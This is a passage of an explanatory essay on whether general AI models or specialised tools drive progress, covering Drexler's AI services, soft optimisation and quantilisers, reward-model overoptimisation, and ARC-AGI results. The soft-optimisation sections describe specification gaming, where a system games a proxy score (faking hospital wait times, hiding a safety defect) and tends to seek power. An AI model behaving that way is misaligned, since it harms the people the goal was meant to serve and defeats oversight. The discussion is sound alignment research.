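How much specialists gain depends on the problem. Boosted trees have long been the usual choice for tables of data, such as a bank's records of past loans. A program fits a small decision tree to the data, fits a second tree to the errors the first one left, and continues for hundreds of trees. If the first tree values a house at $300,000 and it sold for $340,000, the program fits the next tree to the $40,000 error. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared methods on 45 datasets and found that trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized tables. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, in *Nature*. It takes a new table as input and fills in the missing column without any change to its weights.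 On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN is specialised in that it only handles tables, but it doesn't need separate training for each new table, as earlier methods did.

Weather forecasting has moved from physical simulation towards learned models. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from about 40 years of weather records. In a 2024 paper, its developers reported that it beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European forecasting centre has run its own learned model alongside its physical one since February 2025. A language model is a poor substitute for these models because there is far too much weather data to write out as text. GenCast describes the weather at one moment with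 more than 80 numbers at each of about a million points.

AlphaFold, the best-known specialized AI system, predicts the shape a protein folds into. It compares versions of the protein from many species, because two parts of the chain that tend to change together as the protein evolves probably touch when it is folded. In the 2020 round of the field's main contest, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and better programming could not have replaced those measurements.

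In chess the gap between specialists and people is enormous. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the program Stockfish has a rating above 3,600 on lists that compare engines. The two scales aren't strictly comparable. If they were, the standard formula would give Carlsen an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(3600-2882)/400}}\approx 0.016$$

or fewer than two points in 100 games. Language models were much weaker than Carlsen when several of them played a tournament in August 2025. Carlsen, who commented on the final, put the winner, OpenAI's o3, at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Newer models are presumably better, but a phone can run Stockfish for almost nothing.

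Scheduling is a harder test for a language model because one broken rule makes the whole schedule invalid. If a hospital has 20 shifts and 10 nurses, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign them. When a constraint solver assigns a nurse to Monday night, it immediately deduces the consequences, such as that the same nurse can't work on Tuesday morning. That deduction eliminates 10¹⁸ assignments. When the solver reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another assignment, which XCON never had to do. In 2024 Yilun Hao and colleagues tested language models on planning trips with many requirements. The best model at the time, o1-preview, found a workable plan in 10% of cases. When they had a language model write the requirements in a form that a solver could use, the success rate was 93.9%. Today's models would do better alone, but the solver would still be cheaper and would detect when no plan exists.

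| Problem | Language model alone | Calling an existing tool | Writing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | Rough predictions for small tables | Yes, in a few lines of code | Boosted trees, yes; TabPFN also needs a large training run |
| Weather | Impractical, because of the amount of data | Yes, with a published model and current measurements | Only with decades of records and many chips |
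| Protein structure | Poorly suited, since the answer is thousands of exact coordinates | Yes | Only with the laboratory data AlphaFold used |
| Chess | Plays, but well below the best engines | Yes | Yes, since the search methods are public |
| Scheduling | Small cases | Yes, by writing out the constraints | A simple solver, yes; a competitive one is much more work |

These examples support the weak form, and I expect most of them to keep doing so, because calling a small program takes much less computing power than running a large model. They give much less support to the strong form. AlphaFold, GenCast and TabPFN all use attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, so they are built largely from the same parts as language models but trained on different data. Google DeepMind has also trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions, and it reached a rating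 of 2895 in fast online games against people without searching ahead. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trend across machine learning, in which a few general designs have replaced methods that researchers made for a single subject. Constraint solvers and Stockfish's search are exceptions.

### An agent that picks its tools

Suppose someone asks an AI agent whether to move an outdoor wedding planned for next weekend. The agent runs a weather model, gives the forecast and the guests' travel times to a solver, and explains the options. If agents like this could do the full range of work that people do, the weak form would be true, because they would rely on specialised tools for much of that work. But the strong form would be false in the sense that matters most for AGI, because one general method would choose the tools, use them and interpret the results.

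A supporter of the strong form can say that this agent contains several methods, so no single method produced its intelligence. The same disagreement arises over whether a language model that runs Python is neurosymbolic. The objection is stronger if people had to build all the tools in advance, because an agent that could only choose from a fixed set would be stuck when it met a problem that none of them could solve.

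Specialized programs often cannot handle conditions they were not prepared for. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) recalls that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. Even a beginner can play on a new map. More programs like AlphaStar would cover more maps, but something would still have to handle a map nobody had prepared for.

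The whole system is also limited by how well it chooses tools. If an agent picks and sets up the right tool 95% of the time, and the tool is right 99.9% of the time, then about 95% of its answers will be right. Making the tool perfect would add only a tenth of a percentage point. So once the tools are good, accuracy depends mostly on the general part of the system, which counts against the view that the language model is just another tool.

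A good test of the strong form would be to give an agent an ordinary computer, raw data and a problem for which no tool exists, and see whether it can build one. The table suggests that the agent would often succeed when the method is public or it can generate its own data. Neither an agent nor a human team could build a tool that requires 40 years of weather records without having those records.

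### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, took the idea of many tools much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that a large collection of AI services could do everything people expect from AGI without any one system having all the abilities. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

A service, such as one that translates documents, does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translation may require knowing a great deal about history and science, but the system has no reason to do anything after it delivers the translation. When no service exists for a task, Drexler argues, other services could develop one, because developing a service is itself a task. The collection as a whole could therefore keep acquiring new abilities even though no part of it was general. If a hospital wants a system that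 only detects a rare fracture in X-rays, one service could help define the task, others could collect images and train candidate systems, and another could try to find their mistakes.

Drexler separates learning from competence. The two go together in people, since the surgeon who learns an operation also performs it. AI developers can keep them apart, as they do when they release a language model with fixed weights. Drexler thinks this makes a single self-improving AGI unnecessary. It would need the same abilities as a set of separate services, but inside one opaque system, whereas people can test separate services one by one and have them check each other's work. He also expected services to come first, because they grow out of ordinary research and development, while AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs.

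Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that services would probably come first but thinks a single agent would eventually outperform them at most tasks. He cites deep learning's record in computer vision and language, where systems that learned a whole task overtook systems that people had divided into parts.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that many tasks divide cleanly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it constantly, so it is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services needed these abilities, building them once would be more efficient. A system that could learn new tasks quickly would save the trouble of training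 a new service for each one, but it would be very close to an AGI.

Language models have mostly confirmed this, since one pretrained network can do many different jobs and the user only has to ask in ordinary language. Drexler's point about hidden complexity is weaker now that one training process has put so many abilities into one network. Ease of use doesn't rule out separate services, though, because Drexler allows for one that coordinates the others and gives the user a single point of contact. Parts of his forecast also look accurate. Companies do adapt general models to narrow jobs, and agents that do bounded tasks for human researchers have sped up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

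A modern agent that calls tools has the broad knowledge that Ngo expected and hands out bounded tasks as Drexler expected. The remaining dispute is about the coordinator, which combines the services. Ngo thinks that combining services well on new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, and that carrying out complex plans could mean working towards a goal for a very long time. Companies would also have a reason to remove people from the loop once their advice no longer improved the results. A coordinator with the goal of maximising shareholder value would then pursue it without limit, even if each service it used had only a bounded task. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

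## The case for soft optimisation

Drexler's coordinator would be dangerous because its goal is only nearly right. Shareholders usually gain when a company makes things people want, but they can also gain when the company hides a safety defect. A system that searches hard enough for ways to maximise the share price will find this one too. Soft optimisation limits how hard the system searches, so a mistake in the goal does less damage.

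### When the score and the goal part

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten waits in its emergency department. The system scores each plan by how many minutes it would cut from the average recorded wait. The plan's true value is what it is worth to patients, measured in the same units.

| Plan | How often a human manager would choose it | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
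| Move staff breaks away from busy hours | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| Add an evening nurse | 15% | 12 | 11 |
| Open a separate line for minor injuries | 4.9% | 20 | 18 |
| Start the clock only when a doctor is free | 0.1% | 60 | −50 |

The score is an excellent guide for the first four plans. Changing the clock makes the recorded wait almost disappear while patients wait longer than before, and a system that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose this one. The people who designed the score need not have been careless, because it overstates the benefit by only 0.36 minutes on average when plans are weighted by how often managers choose them.

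This is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal when someone optimises it hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear in roughly the following order as optimisation gets stronger. In the regressional form, the top-scoring option was partly lucky. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an option that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be about 5 points above. This is harmless, since a higher score still means a better option. In the causal form, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score does not advance the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. In the extremal form, the score stops tracking the goal among extreme options that nobody has checked, and in the adversarial form another agent manipulates the score.

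Soft optimisation mainly targets the extremal form. A well-known argument that AI is dangerous also depends on this form. As *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) explains, the argument assumes that if a system optimised the world for a slightly wrong description of human values, the result would be worthless according to the correct description.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones whose probabilities add up to $q$, and picks one of these at random, weighted by their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, calls this a compromise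 between a human and a maximiser.

With $q = 0.1$, the hospital's quantiliser keeps the clock trick (0.1%), the line for minor injuries (4.9%) and enough of the evening-nurse plan to make up 10%. It then chooses the clock trick 1% of the time, the separate line 49% and the nurse 50%. Other values of $q$ give different results:

| $q$ | Chance of the clock trick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
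| 1 (imitates managers) | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 11.2 |
| 0.001 (always takes the top score) | 100% | −50 |

Taylor's theorem limits the harm. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's probability, and $c(a)$ any cost that is never negative. The quantiliser drops some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by $q$, so $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. Therefore

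$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. If people cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes it at most once in 100,000. The proof works for any such cost, so the designers don't have to foresee every possible disaster. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

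The guarantee holds only if the hidden effects are mostly bad. If good managers also do valuable things that the score ignores, such as keeping experienced nurses from resigning, a quantiliser might discard the plans that include them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

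Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward, and a maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theorem's guarantee applied.

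### Many choices in a row

Taylor's bound covers a single choice, but an AI agent makes thousands. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps, and people take each step one time in ten, independently. They complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If each step makes up the top-scoring tenth of what people do at that point, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ that chooses one step at a time is certain to take all six and cause the disaster. Over $n$ separate choices, the factor in the bound grows from $1/q$ to $(1/q)^n$, which is a million in this example.

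If the total harm is just the sum of the harms each choice does separately, it still stays within $1/q$ times the base total. The problem is harm that comes from a combination of choices, such as a series of trades that together crash a market.

One remedy is to quantilise over complete plans instead of single steps, which brings the factor back to $1/q$. But complete plans are much harder to generate and compare, and the world may change before the agent has finished one. The other is to optimise more gently at each step. To keep the overall factor at 10 over six steps, each step would need $q \approx 0.68$. Over 1,000 steps, each would need $q \approx 0.998$, and the agent would hardly differ from the people it imitates.

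### The penalty used in language-model training

Language-model developers commonly use a related method. To train a model on people's preferences, they first build a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and the language model then learns to score well on it. The reward model is most reliable for answers like those it learned from. So developers subtract a penalty when the language model drifts away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective, which in simpler notation is

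$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the reference model's probability for answer $y$, $p(y)$ is the trained model's, $r(y)$ is the reward and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart. The best possible policy is

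$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

because the objective equals a constant minus $b$ times the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is smallest when the two are the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward answers.

In the hospital example, $b = 20$ gives the clock trick a probability of 1.5%, similar to the quantiliser's 1%. The probability rises to 18% at $b = 10$ and 97% at $b = 5$. The two methods differ more in how they respond to the size of the error. If the clock trick scored 600 instead of 60, the penalised policy with $b = 20$ would choose it almost every time. The quantiliser would still choose it 1% of the time, because it uses only the ranking.

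### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard for a flawed reward. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised the language model for a proxy's score. The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

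One of their methods, best-of-$n$, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is nearly a quantiliser with $q = 1/n$. The method can't choose a bad answer unless it has drawn one, so the chance of choosing it is at most $n$ times the chance of drawing it once. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since KL for best-of-$n$ is only about $\ln n - 1$, the decline is slow. If the peak came at $n = 150$, it would take roughly 25 million samples to lose the whole gain. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score.

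For reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from its starting point, the curve was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$. The KL penalty limited the model's drift but did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, so it helped no more than stopping the training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

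Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^2$ chance of an error larger than $t$. A model could give an answer with an error above 10,000 once in 100 times and otherwise behave like the reference model. This would raise its average score by at least 100, with a KL of only 0.13. Giving an answer with an error above a million once in 10,000 times would raise the score as much, with a KL of 0.002. As the model chooses larger errors less often, the penalty approaches zero, and the answers are hardly any better than before. If the errors are instead light-tailed, with an $e^{-t}$ chance of an error above $t$, either strategy has a KL of about 100.

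Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true value when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 for a reward gain of about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked so well.

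Their results also apply to quantilisers with a very small $q$. Choosing only answers above a very high threshold fails in the same way when errors are heavy-tailed, because errors put almost all of those answers above the threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the errors are so heavy-tailed that further optimisation lowers the true value.

### Results from 2026

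Recent work has found further weaknesses in the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) studied the phase of training in which over-optimisation begins, using the best model so far as the reference. The usual penalty punishes a model for answers the reference would rarely give, but hardly for abandoning good answers the reference often gave. The model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts if the reference sometimes used them too. A very strong penalty discourages all changes, including improvements.

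*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. In theory, doing this $k$ times should lead to the same policy as training once with a penalty $k$ times weaker. The reward model's scores were similar, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The path a model takes during training evidently affects the result, which is a problem for any safety argument based only on the formula for the best policy.

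The general case for limiting optimisation has become stronger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a broad mathematical setting, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With the same proxy, a sufficiently constrained agent can still improve on the present state. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a useful middle level of optimisation exists, but finding it in a real system is a separate problem.

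### How hard should the system try?

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposes setting $q$ according to how reliable the system's estimate of its goal is. The simplest version follows from Taylor's theorem. If the score overstates true value by $k$ on average under the base distribution, then

$$\text{expected true value} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

For the hospital, $k$ is 0.36, and the best guarantee is 13.6, at $q = 0.05$. If the designers knew only that $k$ was at most twice that, the best choice would be $q = 0.2$, with a guarantee of 10.6. So it is better to optimise more gently when the score is less reliable. Designers can estimate $k$ by checking the score on ordinary cases kept out of training, so they don't need examples of the disasters they want to avoid.

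Gillen's full proposal gives the system a range of possible goals and selects the policy with the best worst-case result across the goals that fit the evidence. That policy isn't always a quantiliser. Sometimes it leaves out the highest-scoring options, where the estimate is least reliable. In the hospital example, this could remove the clock trick altogether.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked on the foundations of this idea in 2023. Their report points out that a system with correct beliefs about how its score might be wrong wouldn't need soft optimisation, because it could work out the expected true value of each action and maximise that. With a good enough estimate of error, the hospital's system could work out that a 60-minute improvement is probably fake. The case for soft optimisation therefore depends on the system's beliefs about its own errors also being wrong.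 The team expects them to be, because nobody knows how to write down correct starting beliefs about human values, and an exact calculation would take too much computing power. Goodhart's law then applies to the system's flawed estimate of true value, just as it did to the original score. That seems right, but it also means that the best amount of softness depends on something the system can't fully know.

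### Aspirations instead of maximums

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician, wants agents that don't maximise anything, and has two objections to quantilisers. Choosing among complete policies may take too much computation in a complex environment, and dangerous ways to reach a goal may be too common for random choice to avoid them. If a tenth of the acceptable plans are dangerous, an agent that picks one at random has a one in ten chance of picking a dangerous plan.

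Heitzig's agents receive an aspiration, which is a range for the expected result. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes how an agent can meet one step by step. Suppose a charity asks an agent to raise between £90,000 and £110,000. A raffle can lead to any total up to £100,000, so the agent lowers its target for that option to £80,000–£100,000. An auction leads to at least £100,000, so the agent raises its target for that option to £100,000–£120,000. If it chooses between them with equal probability, the average total falls within the charity's range. After each step, the agent repeats the procedure from its new position.

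Many policies meet the same aspiration, and Heitzig would choose among them by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power the agent gains along the way. The request must also allow some chance of failure. Otherwise, the agent could turn a modest goal into an extreme one by trying to make success as certain as possible.

Critics reply that a limited goal can still be far too large. An agent that aims to make a few trillion paperclips still has good reason to stop people from switching it off. Heitzig agrees that giving up maximisation is not enough to make an agent safe, and says that an agent that doesn't maximise should also refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals. But to recognise those tasks, the agent would need much of the understanding of human values that soft optimisation was supposed to make less necessary.

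### Lost performance and ordinary-looking actions

The theorem that limits a quantiliser's chance of causing a disaster also limits its chance of success. If people have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a certain proof, a quantiliser with $q = 0.001$ has at most a one-in-a-million chance. To find the proof reliably, it would need $q$ near one in a billion, but then the theorem no longer limits the chance of a disaster that people cause once in a million decisions. Companies that compete on performance would be tempted to keep lowering $q$. Soft optimisation is therefore most useful where good results are fairly common under the base distribution and disasters are far rarer.

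A quantiliser may also take an ordinary-looking action that leads to unlimited optimisation. An agent that aims only for a good enough result could get one by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That is true if the agent imitates a hospital manager, but AI researchers routinely start training runs that maximise a score, so it would be ordinary behaviour for an agent that imitates them. The bound would still hold, but it would allow at least as much harm as the researchers might cause. Gillen suggests an extra penalty if the quantiliser gains much more power than expected.

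*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the worry about power-seeking to quantilisers. If an agent has more outcomes available after gaining power, then the top-scoring outcomes for most possible goals require power, so an agent that picks from the top fraction also tends to seek it. The formal treatment uses a base distribution in which every outcome is equally likely. Human behaviour would be a much safer base, since people rarely try to seize control.

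### Where the base distribution comes from

Soft optimisation is about how hard a system should pursue a goal, and it can't make a weak system capable. A quantiliser needs a base distribution that already produces good actions often enough for it to find them, and a way to rank actions.

A pretrained language model is an obvious source for the reference policy, because it gives a probability to any text a person might write. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's project proposal for AI Safety Camp in 2025, suggests using one this way and accepting only results above a chosen reward threshold. To make this practical for reinforcement learning, Kolb would smoothly cap the reward at the threshold, so the system gains almost nothing from scoring higher. That would also remove the extreme scores that defeat the ordinary penalty. Kolb planned to compare the two methods on small models or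 simple simulated tasks.

Human text isn't automatically a safe base, since it includes fraud, threats and bad medical advice. If one answer in 1,000 from the base model is seriously harmful, the theorem gives no guarantee at $q = 0.001$. Developers would first have to train or filter the model until harmful answers were much rarer.

World models could also benefit from soft optimisation. WARP-JEPA already applies a similar limit by staying close to demonstrated behaviour when it plans. Soft optimisation fits least well with a superlearner like the one Silver's company wants to build, which would have no record of what people normally do. Its developers would have to get a trusted base distribution from somewhere else.

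## Can language models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Critics think language models only recombine what people have written, and fail when a problem requires anything else. If so, more data will help models with familiar problems, but scaling can't produce general intelligence, which requires dealing with situations that no text describes, as people regularly do. Supporters think a network trained on enough different problems learns methods that also work on new ones.

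Researchers generally agree that a language model can multiply two numbers even if their product appears in no document. They disagree about how far a problem can differ from the training data and still be solved. Outsiders can't settle this by inspecting that data, because the leading companies don't publish it. Researchers can instead test models on new puzzles that they keep secret, or on problems that no person has solved.

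### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid is 3 by 3 and the second is 9 by 9, so the second can be divided into nine blocks the size of the first. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the matching block of the large grid contains a copy of the whole small grid, and the other blocks are black. If the top-left and centre squares are red, the copies appear in the top-left and centre blocks. Solving this requires only basic knowledge of ideas such as shape and position.

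ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A puzzle might combine several rules, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The average time people needed per puzzle rose from about 30 seconds in the first version to about five minutes in the second.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game, called tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

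$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions to penalise systems that try everything.

| Date | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (early version) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
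| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of four | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

GPT models' scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Chollet said that o3's result showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models lacked. A model also called o3 later scored 3% on the second version, which suggests that this ability was limited.

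Chollet thinks the later rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores came partly from targeted practice. In an interview excerpt posted by wjfox and funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he estimates that OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 training on puzzles generated from the public samples. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing" because it means trying to guess every possible task in advance. Such practice is a fair reason to discount the score as evidence about unfamiliar problems, but not to ignore it, since a student who practises thousands of puzzles also gets better at ones they haven't seen. Chollet expected companies to do the same with ARC-AGI-3 at greater cost, and outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's rise came from practice on similar games.

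### What the adapted setup adds

OpenAI's models do much of their reasoning in text that users don't see. ARC Prize's standard harness discards this text after each action, so the model starts its next move with only the notes it saved. The adapted harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the older parts when the record gets too long. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in ChatGPT and Codex.

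Neither feature contains any information about the games, but people can also build a solution into a harness. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness contained human strategies for one game, while OpenAI's adapter only supplies memory.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that a system built around the model scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", well above its best standard score. Memory evidently matters more in these games than long reasoning about each move. But a person playing also remembers what they were just thinking, and any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter. The adapted score is therefore better evidence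 about whether a current system can master an unfamiliar game, though the standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface.

The gap between the scores may also look larger than it is, because a model can finish every level and still lose points for taking more actions than the human baseline. With 20% more actions, such a model would score 69%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

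Astra's method is as informative as its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2", and used it to record rules and plan several moves ahead. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. In a separate setup that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote a maze solver for tu93, then added programs for combat and the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs contain explicit rules of the kind Marcus wants, but the model wrote them itself for a game it had just encountered. It is hard to describe this work as retrieving an answer from the training data, though the model's programming skills certainly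 came from there.

When the test launched, Chollet told an interviewer that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He kept to this view when scores rose quickly. In a post quoted in a forum thread started by intenex, he recalls predicting that a leading model would master the test in about a year, depending on how hard companies targeted it, but it took six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also now expects AGI sooner than he had forecast.

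ARC Prize said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games in its ARC-AGI-3 test have fixed goals and completely predictable rules, unlike most work outside games. The ability to work out new games is useful, but Astra's gains there did not extend to every other task. Its standard ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the two models tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Astra had improved in some areas and got worse in others, including banking support and reasoning over long documents.

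### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models that reason in writing four well-known puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and made the puzzles longer. The best solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three discs need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. Adding discs should show whether a system has understood the rule for moving a stack, and so can keep going, or has memorised short solutions and fails.

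The models did well on small stacks but failed almost every time once there were ten discs. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed on the hardest. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Marcus called the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs".

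Critics objected that the models' token limit kept them from writing out the longest solutions. At ten tokens a move, a solution for fifteen discs would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. But ten discs would take only about 10,000, so the limit can't explain why the models had already failed at that size. It is harder to answer the criticism that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle in the study had no solution, and the researchers counted the models' answers to these as failures. Marcus also has a point that the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was an error-ridden text written with AI as a joke.

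The sudden drop may come from accumulated errors rather than a lack of understanding. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will solve eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% and twelve discs less than 2%. A person who wrote out the 4,095 moves for twelve discs by hand would probably make a mistake too. Accumulated errors don't explain why the models' reasoning is shorter on hard puzzles, which looks more like stopping early.

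Later work has shown that the barrier isn't fundamental. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used small language models to solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their system asked for one move at a time and chose among several answers by vote. It also told the models what strategy to follow, so this tested their ability to carry out a method rather than find one. A model that can write and run a program can solve the puzzle without this help. The Astra model that wrote its own solvers for tu93 had a harder task because nobody had told it the rules.

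The Apple result is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably. It is much weaker evidence about what current models can do with new problems. The best evidence on that comes from mathematics.

### Two counterexamples

If a model solves a problem that no one had solved before, it can't have copied the answer from its training data, although it may have used published methods.

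On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about unit distances, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is how to arrange points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. For example, nine points in a 3-by-3 square grid make 12 such pairs. According to the announcement, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026), mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements of many points looked roughly like square grids. The model found a kind of arrangement that produces more pairs.

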